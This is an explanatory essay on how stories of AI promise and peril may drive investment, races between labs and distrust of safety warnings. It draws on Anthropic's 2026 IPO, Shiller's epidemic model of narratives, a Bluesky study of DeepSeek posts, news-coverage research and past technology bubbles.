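# How stories of AI promise and peril affect investment, competition between labs and trust in safety warnings

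## The two stories about AI and the claim that they reinforce each other

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering. The company told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Less than four weeks later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

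Every company that offers shares to the public has to list its risks, so a warning alone proves little. Anthropic's list was still unusual. It fills about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's IPO document, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

People who build, fund and criticise AI describe it both as a source of vast wealth and as a possible cause of catastrophe. Critics, economists and some AI researchers say these descriptions reinforce each other, attracting investment, speeding up competition between frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable general AI models) and making safety warnings harder to believe. Arguments about this claim tend to confuse whether a story about AI is true with what effects telling it has.

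### The stories

Economists use the word "narrative" to mean a story that people retell and that shapes what they expect and do, whether or not it is true. Three narratives about AI matter for the claim.

In the promise story, AI brings very large gains in wealth, science or health. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described a future with cures for terrible diseases, longer and healthier lives, new sources of energy and, after that, travel to the stars. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes this statement along with many similar ones. AI executives tell this story often. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines 14 of their texts, a small sample, and finds that ten combine a nearly utopian future with the belief that technology is the main driver of progress.

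In the peril story, AI causes large harm. It comes in three kinds, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another:

- **Extinction or loss of control.** AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.
- **Mass job loss.** AI does most paid work more cheaply than people can. "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" asked the writers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March 2023.
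- **Misuse.** People use AI to do harm. In its October 2026 document Anthropic listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and added that misuse in biology could do greater damage still.

In the race story, someone will build powerful AI soon, so one's own side must build it first. The side may be a country, as when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". It may also be a firm. In a presentation to investors, which the press reported in 2023, Anthropic forecast that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes both passages.

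### What the stories share and where they part

The promise story and the extinction story both assume that AI will soon be extremely powerful. An AI too weak to cure most diseases would probably also be too weak to end civilisation. Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that "doomers" and accelerationists both consider human-level general AI inevitable and disagree only on whether it will bring extinction or flourishing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology comparable to electricity, reject both visions because both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

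People who tell either story believe that very powerful AI systems will arrive soon if development continues as it has. They don't all see this as inevitable, because anyone who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human minds in every field, must think that a ban could work.

The other peril stories do not require superintelligence. Misuse is possible with far weaker systems, and criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. The job-loss story often describes the same event as the promise story, because an AI that can do most office work saves employers money on wages that employees would otherwise earn.

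Amadori and colleagues trace the split between the race story and the extinction story to a disagreement over whether the makers of superintelligence will be able to control it. People who expect the first builder to dominate everyone else largely agree with those who expect superintelligence to destroy everyone about how fast and how far AI will advance. Their disagreement about control leads to opposite advice, because coming first is worth almost any sacrifice if the makers keep control, but the winner loses along with everyone else if they cannot.

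The two stories lead to very different policies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three positions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wants governments to halt development or regulate it strictly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants AI developed without such restrictions, and wrote in 2023 that slowing it down causes deaths that AI would have prevented. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rejects both the fear and the celebration, and asks who holds power over the technology, including the power to refuse it.

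It is less clear what a believer should do personally, and Amodei is the obvious example. By Nolan's account, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. He also wrote a long essay in 2024 about doubled lifespans and decades of biological progress in a few years. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises that essay for disowning hype at the start and then supplying it. Amodei also runs a company that builds the technology. The race story can make these positions consistent, because if others will build powerful AI anyway, a worried person may conclude that it is better to be in front than to stand aside. A critic will answer that the same reasoning also justifies a very profitable business, and Amodei's words fit either reading.

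### How the pairing came about

People have long told stories of artificial beings that serve their makers or turn on them. Schmer-Galunder traces these stories from Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and Pandora to Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* and the computer HAL 9000. In the modern literature, the hopeful and fearful versions developed at the same time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of the day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a warning on a similar forecast of machine ability in *Superintelligence* (2014).

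Two documents brought the warnings to a wide public in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs would not agree. The letter contains nearly every story about AI. The institute asked about lost jobs and loss of control, condemned an "out-of-control race" between labs, and promised a "flourishing future with AI". The Decoder reported that the signers included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

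The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers, including Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of three leading labs also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei. Unlike the letter, which had demanded that labs stop doing something, the statement asked nothing specific of its signers. Leaders from Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Their absence does not quite fit the view that such warnings are purely advertising, since Meta also had AI to sell.

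Demands have since grown stronger. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public wants it; 134,015 people have signed. A year later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's share sale would describe that risk.

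### A true story can still serve its teller

People soon suspected that warnings about AI feed the excitement about it. Nine days after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the question "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?" The institute acknowledged that it might be wrong, but replied that it knew of no natural barrier to human-level AI and that many leading scientists thought it achievable. The institute was defending the accuracy of its warning, but the question was at least partly about the warning's effects, and an accurate warning can still help sell the technology.

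Coxon insisted in 2026 that the fear inside the labs was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that warning about them still helps sell AI, "intentional or not". The reasoning is that if AI can wipe out civilisation, buyers will assume it can handle office email. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, offers this as an interpretation and does not measure what buyers or investors do.

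The reverse mistake is to treat a speaker's interest in a story as proof that the story is false. A listener might think some danger 10 percent likely, then hear a company warn of it and be convinced that the company would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, so the listener's estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than fall. Changing it takes other evidence, such as test results or the judgement of people with nothing to sell. Some decisions can go ahead while the motive remains in dispute. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that when the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence in September 2026, he noted that people spoke both of "the end of humanity" and of "marketing hype" and wrote that governments had to act in either case.

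### Some terms from finance

Much of the claim concerns money. A share is a portion of a company's ownership and entitles its holder to the same portion of any profits the company pays out. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares.

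Anthropic's IPO shows why stories could plausibly matter so much to valuations. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), for a total of about $81.3 billion. The price reached $114.99 on the first day of trading, and CBS News put the valuation at that price above $2 trillion. Those figures imply more than 17 billion shares in all, so the sale covered less than 6 percent of the company. The people trading that small part set a price for the whole company, and that price can jump when expectations change, even if the business stays the same.

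A bond is a loan that investors can trade. If a bond pays its holder $1,050 in a year, a buyer who gets it for $1,000 earns 5 percent. This yearly return at the current price is the bond's yield. If demand pushes the price up to $1,020, the yield falls to about 2.9 percent because the payment is still $1,050. Buyers of bonds exchange money now for money later, so the yield may partly reflect what lenders expect of the future.

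Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on lasting assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Labs often don't make this expenditure themselves. Anthropic, for example, has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for cloud computing and leased equipment. When a cloud company builds a data centre because of such a promise, the cloud company makes the capital expenditure and loses money if the lab's customers fail to appear.

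### The claim as four links

Belsunces Gonçalves gives the fullest academic statement of how the stories work together. In this account, the promises lie so far in the future that nobody can check them now, which keeps investors and journalists interested for longer than an ordinary product launch would. The prospect of breakthroughs and profit attracts funding, while the threats hold attention and let the people who build AI appear to be its responsible guardians. Together, the two stories make the technology look urgent and unavoidable. This is a theory based on the published statements of AI leaders, and it does not test whether the stories led anyone to invest, race or stop listening to warnings. Testing it would require examining each causal link separately, because one can fail while the others hold.

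To reinforce each other, the two stories must first spread. Economists sometimes model this with equations borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which a story grows if each teller passes it on to more than one other person. Evidence that interest jumps with every new product and dies within weeks would count against the claim, as would evidence that the stories of promise and peril reach separate audiences and so have little chance to reinforce each other.

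Next, the stories must attract capital beyond what sales and the visible abilities of the models would have attracted anyway. The promise of profit would unsurprisingly draw investors, but the bolder part of the claim is that warnings of peril draw them too. The scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology's power, rests on a similar suspicion. If share prices and funding did not respond to warnings of catastrophe, or fell after them, the promise story might still be attracting money, but the peril story would not be adding to it.

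Even the direction of the stories' effect on racing between labs is uncertain. The claim is that labs spend more, release sooner or skimp on safety work because the stories persuade them that a rival is close to a decisive prize. The pause letter was based on the opposite expectation, that labs would themselves like to stop and that a public warning could help them do it together. It would count against the claim if labs slowed down together after a widely heard warning, or if they competed just as hard when only ordinary customers were at stake.

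The last link is that when a company both sells AI and warns about it, people may see the warning as salesmanship and discount it, along with similar warnings from scientists who have nothing to sell. An experiment can test this by showing people identical warnings attributed to different sources. The link fails if people believe the company as much as the independent scientist, or believe it more because they assume no firm would frighten its own customers without good reason.

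## How stories about AI spread and what the press carries

Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, proposed that the stories people tell each other at the time partly explain why a recession starts, and that economists should measure how those stories spread. Economists often explain recessions through feedback, in which people who earn less spend less, so other people earn less too. This feedback explains why a recession gets worse but not why it starts.

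Stories could affect investment considerably, because few investors reach decisions alone. In a survey Shiller and a colleague published in 1989, individual investors had talked to an average of 20 people about a typical investment, and only 23 percent had done any analysis of their own.

### A story as an epidemic

Shiller borrowed a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 to describe disease. It divides a population of N people into three groups. S is the number who have not heard the story, I the number who are telling it, and R the number who have heard it but no longer tell it. Everyone mixes freely with everyone else. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

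dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

The left side of each equation is how fast a group grows or shrinks. S times I is the number of possible pairs of one listener and one teller, and the contagion rate c is the share of those pairs in which the teller passes on the story during one unit of time. A listener who takes up the story leaves the first group and joins the second, so cSI has a minus sign in the first equation and a plus sign in the second. Tellers stop when they forget the story or lose interest. The recovery rate r is the share who stop in each unit of time, and they move to the third group.

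The second equation also shows when a story grows. Factoring out I gives dI/dt = (cS − r)I, so the number of tellers rises only while cS is greater than r, that is, while tellers win over new tellers faster than they drop out. A teller stays active for 1/r units of time on average and wins over cS people per unit of time, or cS/r people in total. The value of cS/r at the start is the story's reproduction number, and the story spreads if it is above one.

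Shiller's example starts with one person in a group of 100 telling the story, with c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. The first teller wins over about half a person per unit of time (0.005 × 99) and keeps going for 20 units, so the reproduction number is 9.9. The number of tellers peaks when only ten people have not heard the story, because cS then equals r (0.005 × 10 = 0.05). At that point, about 67 people are telling the story and 23 have stopped. The number of tellers then falls, but practically everyone eventually hears the story.

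Both c and r stay constant. The story fades without anyone disproving it, because it runs out of new listeners. If talk about AI faded, that alone would be weak evidence that people had stopped believing what they had heard.

A less catchy story can spread at first and still not reach most people. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(c/r)S, so the number who have not heard the story shrinks exponentially as R grows, with S = 99e^(−(c/r)R). If the story dies out after reaching half the population, S and R both end at 50, and c/r must equal ln(99/50)/50, or about 0.014. Shiller takes this as the threshold for "going viral". A story grows at first if c/r is above 1/99, or about 0.010, so a story with a value between the two gains tellers and then fades before half the population has heard it. In Shiller's example c/r is 0.1, about seven times the threshold for going viral.

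The ratio c/r determines how far a story spreads, and the sizes of c and r determine how fast. Doubling both gives the same reach in half the time. The equations have no term for truth, and Shiller concludes that an idea's lasting influence reflects how contagious it was at first and is not evidence of whether it was correct.

The way people tell a story can greatly affect c, the contagion rate. Shiller's main illustration is the Laffer curve, a diagram suggesting that a government can sometimes raise more money by cutting taxes. The economist Arthur Laffer is supposed to have drawn it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, at a dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, though he could not remember the dinner. Hardly anyone noticed the curve until 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published a colourful account of the evening. Newspaper mentions then rose sharply and peaked in 1981. The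 underlying idea, that high taxes discourage work, goes back at least to Adam Smith.

Later researchers have adapted the model to ideas. People may stop telling a story because they assume everyone knows it. They may also go on acting on a story long after they stop talking about it, in which case a count of mentions would underestimate its influence. Shiller also suggests that one story can raise the contagion rate of another on the same subject by reminding people of it. This is close to the claim that the promise and peril stories reinforce each other, since news of an AI breakthrough could get people talking about both cures and catastrophe. Shiller doesn't estimate how strong this effect might be.

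### Two months of posts about DeepSeek

People also hear stories from television and newspapers, so a burst of talk doesn't prove that a story is spreading from person to person. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tried to separate the influence of the press from word of mouth. They studied posts on the social network Bluesky in January and February 2025 about DeepSeek R1, a language model released on 20 January by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as the leading closed models and had cost far less to train.

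The researchers searched for "starter packs", lists of accounts that Bluesky users put together for others to follow. They sorted the packs into six AI communities and eleven academic disciplines, and recorded who followed whom within each group. They counted a user as a teller for 24 hours after any post containing "deepseek" or "deep seek". In Shiller's model, everyone can meet everyone, but in this version a user can catch the story only from accounts they follow.

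On its own, such a model would count every new post as spread through the network, including posts by people who had just read about DeepSeek in a newspaper. The researchers added a term for outside news and set its peak at 27 January, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and Nvidia's shares plunged. To estimate the term's size, they looked at users who followed nobody then posting about DeepSeek, since those users had probably heard the news elsewhere. They compared the rate at which these users began to post that day with the rate in a quiet period. They then fitted the rate of spread within the network to the rest of the activity and converted it into a reproduction number for each stretch of days.

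| Group | Response to outside news, as a multiple of the normal rate | Reproduction number at peak activity | Share of group that posted in the two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 111.7 | 1.81 | 19.8% |
| Anti-AI activists | 109.6 | 1.08 | 16.0% |
| AI researchers | 18.9 | 1.37 | 10.7% |
| Computer scientists | 77.5 | 1.46 | 9.7% |
| Sociologists and anthropologists | 505.0 | 1.40 | 2.7% |
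| Economists | 341.6 | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| Geneticists and biotechnologists | 76.1 | 0.74 | 2.0% |

The two activist groups reacted almost equally to the news itself, but the pro-AI activists kept discussing it for longer. Their activity peaked 2.9 days after 27 January, compared with 1.4 days for the anti-AI activists. About half of the difference in reproduction number comes from the structure of the pro-AI network, which amplifies stories more, and the other half from pro-AI activists' greater tendency to pass the story on. Economists responded strongly to the news but barely spread it among themselves. Some of the very large increases in posting mostly reflect how little a group normally says about DeepSeek. Sociologists, for example, posted at 505 times their usual rate, but fewer than 3 percent of them posted at all.

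The two groups differed less in practice than their reproduction numbers of 1.81 and 1.08 suggest. If those numbers had held throughout in Shiller's simple model, the story would have reached nearly three-quarters of a large population at 1.81 and about one in seven at 1.08. In fact, 19.8 percent of the pro-AI group and 16.0 percent of the anti-AI group posted during the two months. The reproduction numbers cover only a short period around each group's peak and come without margins of error. The groups are also small, with 349 pro-AI and 588 anti-AI members, of whom about 69 and 94 posted.

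Huynh and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, so the users are not typical even of Bluesky. The model counts people who drop out and come back as new participants, and in one group this made the total more than double the true number. It also has no term for outside news about the original release on 20 January, so it counts posts set off by that early news as spread through the network. People also tend to follow others who share their interests. Two friends who both care about AI may post a day apart because each read a different article, and the model would count this as contagion.

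Even a perfect estimate would cover only one event on one platform. It would not show that investors behave like activists on Bluesky, or that anyone who posted then bought or sold anything. The search for "deepseek" also matches every kind of post about the company, so users who predicted cheap medical advice for everyone, feared for jobs or wanted America to catch up with China would all count as spreading the same story.

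The researchers also tracked posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. For four of them, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, posts jumped at a launch or scandal and then dropped back. Posts about Claude rose in early 2026, before either of the Claude events the researchers had marked, and stayed high. The rise and fall in the other four is weak evidence against the claim that AI stories build on each other, since it suggests that interest needs a new event each time. But people may stop mentioning one product and carry the larger story over to the next, which a count of product names would miss.

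Some AI news travels between users. The reproduction number for engineers' posts about DeepSeek reached 1.27. When the researchers applied the same method to engineers' posts about the "No Kings" rally, an American political protest in June 2025, the number was almost zero and nearly all the activity took place on a single day.

### Hope and caution in the news

Outside news sets off much of the talk about AI, so its content matters. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times, which found both growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Stories of promise and loss of control can reinforce each other only if people encounter them in the same place, as readers of that newspaper, at least, did.

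Stories of great promise or catastrophe were rare in the American press shortly before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzes 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks in 37 percent. Few articles made extravagant promises, and more expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Over half mentioned AI's technical limitations. Only five raised the fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

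ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and coverage of AI surged the following year. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by twelve English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify each article's moral and tone. Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more common in the morals of North American articles, while "development", "prosperity" and "progress" were more common elsewhere. The models rated 33.1 percent of the North American articles as negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions.

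American and Canadian journalists may be no more worried about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman also drew a comparison sample of 1,000 articles per region that were not mainly about AI, and 40.8 percent of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than among the region's articles on AI. The comparison is a little shaky, because the researchers' published instructions had the language models judge how an article portrayed AI, which is an odd thing to judge in an article on something else. A second calculation supports the same conclusion. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for tone.

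The study also counts mild concerns as cautionary. Its cautionary keywords include "privacy", "fairness", "transparency" and "trust", so an article about biased hiring software counts the same as one about human extinction. The study can therefore show how worried the coverage sounds but not how often newspapers warn of extinction.

In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that connected AI with a Danish company. They judged tone from headlines and subheadings, and rated 47 percent of the articles positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. A third of the articles were mainly about strategy and positioning, meaning how companies use AI to get ahead. Trade publications were more positive than national news media.

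The Danish press also rarely covered companies that made little or no use of AI. Vestergaard and colleagues cite European statistics showing that 42 percent of Danish companies used AI in 2025, which was among the highest shares in Europe but still a minority. A manager who judged from the news would probably have thought competitors were further ahead with AI than they were.

These studies differ too much in country, method and subject to show a trend, but in all of them business coverage is more positive about AI. In the American sample from before ChatGPT, benefits dominated in 58 percent of The Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29 percent of The Washington Post's. So investors who rely mainly on business news probably hear more about AI's promise than the general public does.

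### Which dangers get into print

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Every article reported at least one negative effect of AI, and an article could fall into several categories. Among the United States articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic and environmental harm (a category that includes growing inequality); 31.1 percent covered malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation; and 20.0 percent covered safety failures and limitations.

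That last category includes both loss of control and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so extinction stories must make up less than a fifth of this American coverage of AI's harms, and probably much less. Misuse and economic damage get more space, and neither requires AI to be especially powerful. Much of the bad news is about ordinary fraud, unfairness and error, which weakens the idea that frightening news about AI generally advertises its strength.

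American outlets emphasised different dangers depending on their political leaning. Among articles about AI's harms in right-leaning outlets, 43.1 percent covered malicious use and 25.7 percent covered socioeconomic damage. In left-leaning outlets, the figures were 36.2 and 36.7 percent. When writing about safety failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about catastrophe and loss of control over civilisation. So people who hear that AI is dangerous may think of different dangers, depending on what they read.

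Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the 178,172 articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample probably misses much of the subscription press that investors read. The study also stops in 2024, before the louder warnings of 2026. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) examined two subscription newspapers, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and also found that effects on society and the economy came up most often.

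The extinction story can be memorable even when it is uncommon. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers. The researchers propose that journalists become actors in a drama about AI as well as reporting on it. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. In Shiller's terms, such a comparison could raise a story's contagion rate, much as the napkin did for the Laffer curve. None of the content studies measures whether readers repeat what they read.

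### Who gets quoted

The AI industry has a great deal of influence over this coverage. An early British study, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, followed six news outlets for eight months in 2018. The industry's concerns shaped most of the articles, and industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* puts the industry's share of sources at 33 percent.

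The share was much higher in a more recent American sample. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people inside the industry "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The sample is narrow, and the difference from the British figure may be due more to the choice of outlet than to any change over time.

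An article's tone is closely related to whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues separated articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, either as sellers or as university researchers developing it. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, and in 12 percent of those that quoted no one with a stake. Extravagant language, where it appeared, often came in one or two sentences connected with people in the industry.

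An article's subject could account for both its sources and its tone, so this doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone. A journalist writing about a product launch will call the company that made the product, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call somebody else. Journalists also sometimes added criticism of their own, which is why drawbacks dominated in 21 percent of the articles that quoted only interested parties.

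Warnings of catastrophe do not seem to be a reliable way to get publicity. The media-monitoring firm CARMA reports in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which draws on 12,000 articles from 2025, that OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage and Elon Musk 27 percent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei received 4 percent, though he warns of disaster more often than most chief executives.

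In 2025, a popular chatbot seems to have brought far more press attention than a reputation for caution. OpenAI had the best-known product, though, and the figures don't show how much attention Anthropic would have received if it had kept quiet about the risks. They also predate Anthropic's share sale and most of the growth in posts about Claude.

### Whether the story or the event comes first

Newspaper coverage is an unreliable guide to what the public expects, because readers may disagree with what they read or distrust it. AI can add to that distrust. In a 2025 survey of 12,000 people in six countries, which Vestergaard and colleagues cite, 39 percent said that journalists' use of AI makes journalism less credible.

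Shiller has better evidence on investors' expectations. Since 1989 he has surveyed institutional investors and wealthy Americans about the chance of a stock market crash. They generally overestimate it, and their answers are affected by the news they read, especially on front pages. They also gave higher probabilities if an earthquake had struck within 30 miles of their home in the previous 30 days.

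The earthquake result is useful because a falling market cannot cause an earthquake, so the earthquake must have affected people's expectations. Most stories about the economy don't allow such a clean test. Suppose a chip maker announces record profits, its shares rise, newspapers praise AI and people repeat what they have read. The story will spread as the share price rises, whether or not it persuades anybody to buy. Shiller acknowledged that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that changes in popular stories cause booms or recessions, and that he could not rule out that the causation runs entirely the other way.

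During the DeepSeek episode, posts on Bluesky peaked in the days after Nvidia's shares fell, and the fall was one of the reasons DeepSeek was in the news. Someone who compared weekly totals of posts with weekly share prices would see a strong connection and might conclude that the posts had frightened investors. Even when talk comes before a price change, it may not be the cause, since journalists and traders can both be reacting to the same rumour.

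In *The Hype Index*, Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025) counted news about roughly 100 large American companies between December 2023 and April 2025, and compared each sector's share of the news with its share of total market value. Information technology received about 19 percent of the news, nearly the most of any sector. But relative to market value, it received the least coverage of all eleven sectors, about half of what its size would predict.

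This fits the view that journalists write about technology companies because they are large. It would also fit the opposite view, that excited news drives up technology share prices, because higher prices would raise the sector's market value and so lower its coverage relative to that value. An average over sixteen months cannot distinguish between the two.

A more basic weakness of word counts is that they often miss the story. "AI will cure cancer" and "AI will not cure cancer" contain nearly the same words. Scoring texts as positive or negative helps distinguish these two, but it would still group a warning about extinction with a complaint about a clumsy chatbot. *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews* (Taibi and Osterrieder, 2026) found that research on financial narratives often reduces them to tone, topic or both, and lacks a common theory of what a narrative is.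 Shiller compares stories to jokes, which work only if the teller delivers them just right, and word counts cannot capture delivery.

Experiments avoid the problem of order, because the researcher decides who hears which story. Shiller cites experiments in marketing, health and charitable giving in which people responded strongly to stories. These experiments make it plausible that a story about AI could change how people use their money, but they don't show how much AI spending resulted from such stories.

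Markets and warnings about them can also influence each other within a single episode. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, suggested that "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Rising prices had prompted the warning, which then made markets fall from Tokyo to New York. The fall did not last, and by July 1997 American share indices had reached new records. The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* recalls the speech and asks whether talk of an AI bubble might likewise alarm investors when it is new and be ignored once everybody has heard it.

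## What past technology bubbles show about the part stories play

American technology shares kept rising for more than three years after Greenspan's remark. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by September 2002. The internet still did much of what its promoters had promised. A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what later earnings support, followed by a collapse, so a technology can succeed while most people who bought shares in it lose money.

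In February 2000 investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which sold about as much in a day as eToys sold in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys described online retail as a land grab, in which a company should win customers first and worry about profit later. The company's shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and it closed in March 2001.

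The land-grab story may not have caused the high price. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against inferring a cause only from cases where the effect occurred, using an example from horse racing. Someone who studied only champions might decide that oats make horses fast, although the horses that finished last may have eaten oats too. Understanding what part stories play in bubbles therefore also requires studying technologies that never had a bubble.

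### Fifty-eight technologies

Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from research on long waves in economic activity. Economists had chosen these innovations for their importance, whether or not a crash had made them famous, so the list includes many without a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch read histories and newspapers of the time to learn how people expected to make money from each innovation. Share prices were harder to find, and for the telephone the researchers had to rebuild a price index from old Boston newspapers.

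They concluded that four factors make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about how a technology will earn money and for whom. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether radio's profits would come from broadcasting, from selling radio sets or from making transmitters. Department stores ran stations at a loss to attract shoppers. Investors with different theories could all find something to buy, which raised share prices across the sector.

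Investors also need a pure play, a company whose value depends almost entirely on the technology. They can then bet on the story directly by buying its shares, and journalists have a protagonist to write about. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the pure play for radio. Its shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932.

Stories about commercial success lead investors to believe the same things, often after a dramatic event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public, although his flight had not shown that airlines could make a profit.

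The remaining factor is novice investors, who are more likely to mistake a guess for knowledge. Many professionals were also inexperienced in the dot-com years. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2000.

Goldfarb and Kirsch combine the four factors into a score from 0 to 8, where 8 marks the conditions most likely to produce a bubble. Aviation and broadcast radio had all four. The laser had no event that focused investors' attention and no plausible story about how a new company would profit from it, and it produced no boom and bust. FM radio did not produce one either, probably because it improved a business that already existed. By the 1930s broadcasters knew that advertising could pay for programmes, and the Depression had driven most novices out of the market.

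Insulin is a useful case for judging stories about AI's promise. It kept diabetic children alive, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. Apparently the prospect of an enormous benefit to humanity is not enough to excite investors, and they also need a way to invest in it.

The best evidence that bubbles depend partly on how easily people can buy shares comes from electric lighting in Cleveland and London. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve electric arc lamps, and the press was enthralled. Wealthy local businessmen financed Brush's company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy. In London, investors could trade shares in small companies and had up to two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in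 the company that sold Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 in value in three days. The lamps were equally impressive in both cities, but only London had a bubble. The market also helped to shape the story, because British newspapers began to cover electric light as an investment as well as a marvel.

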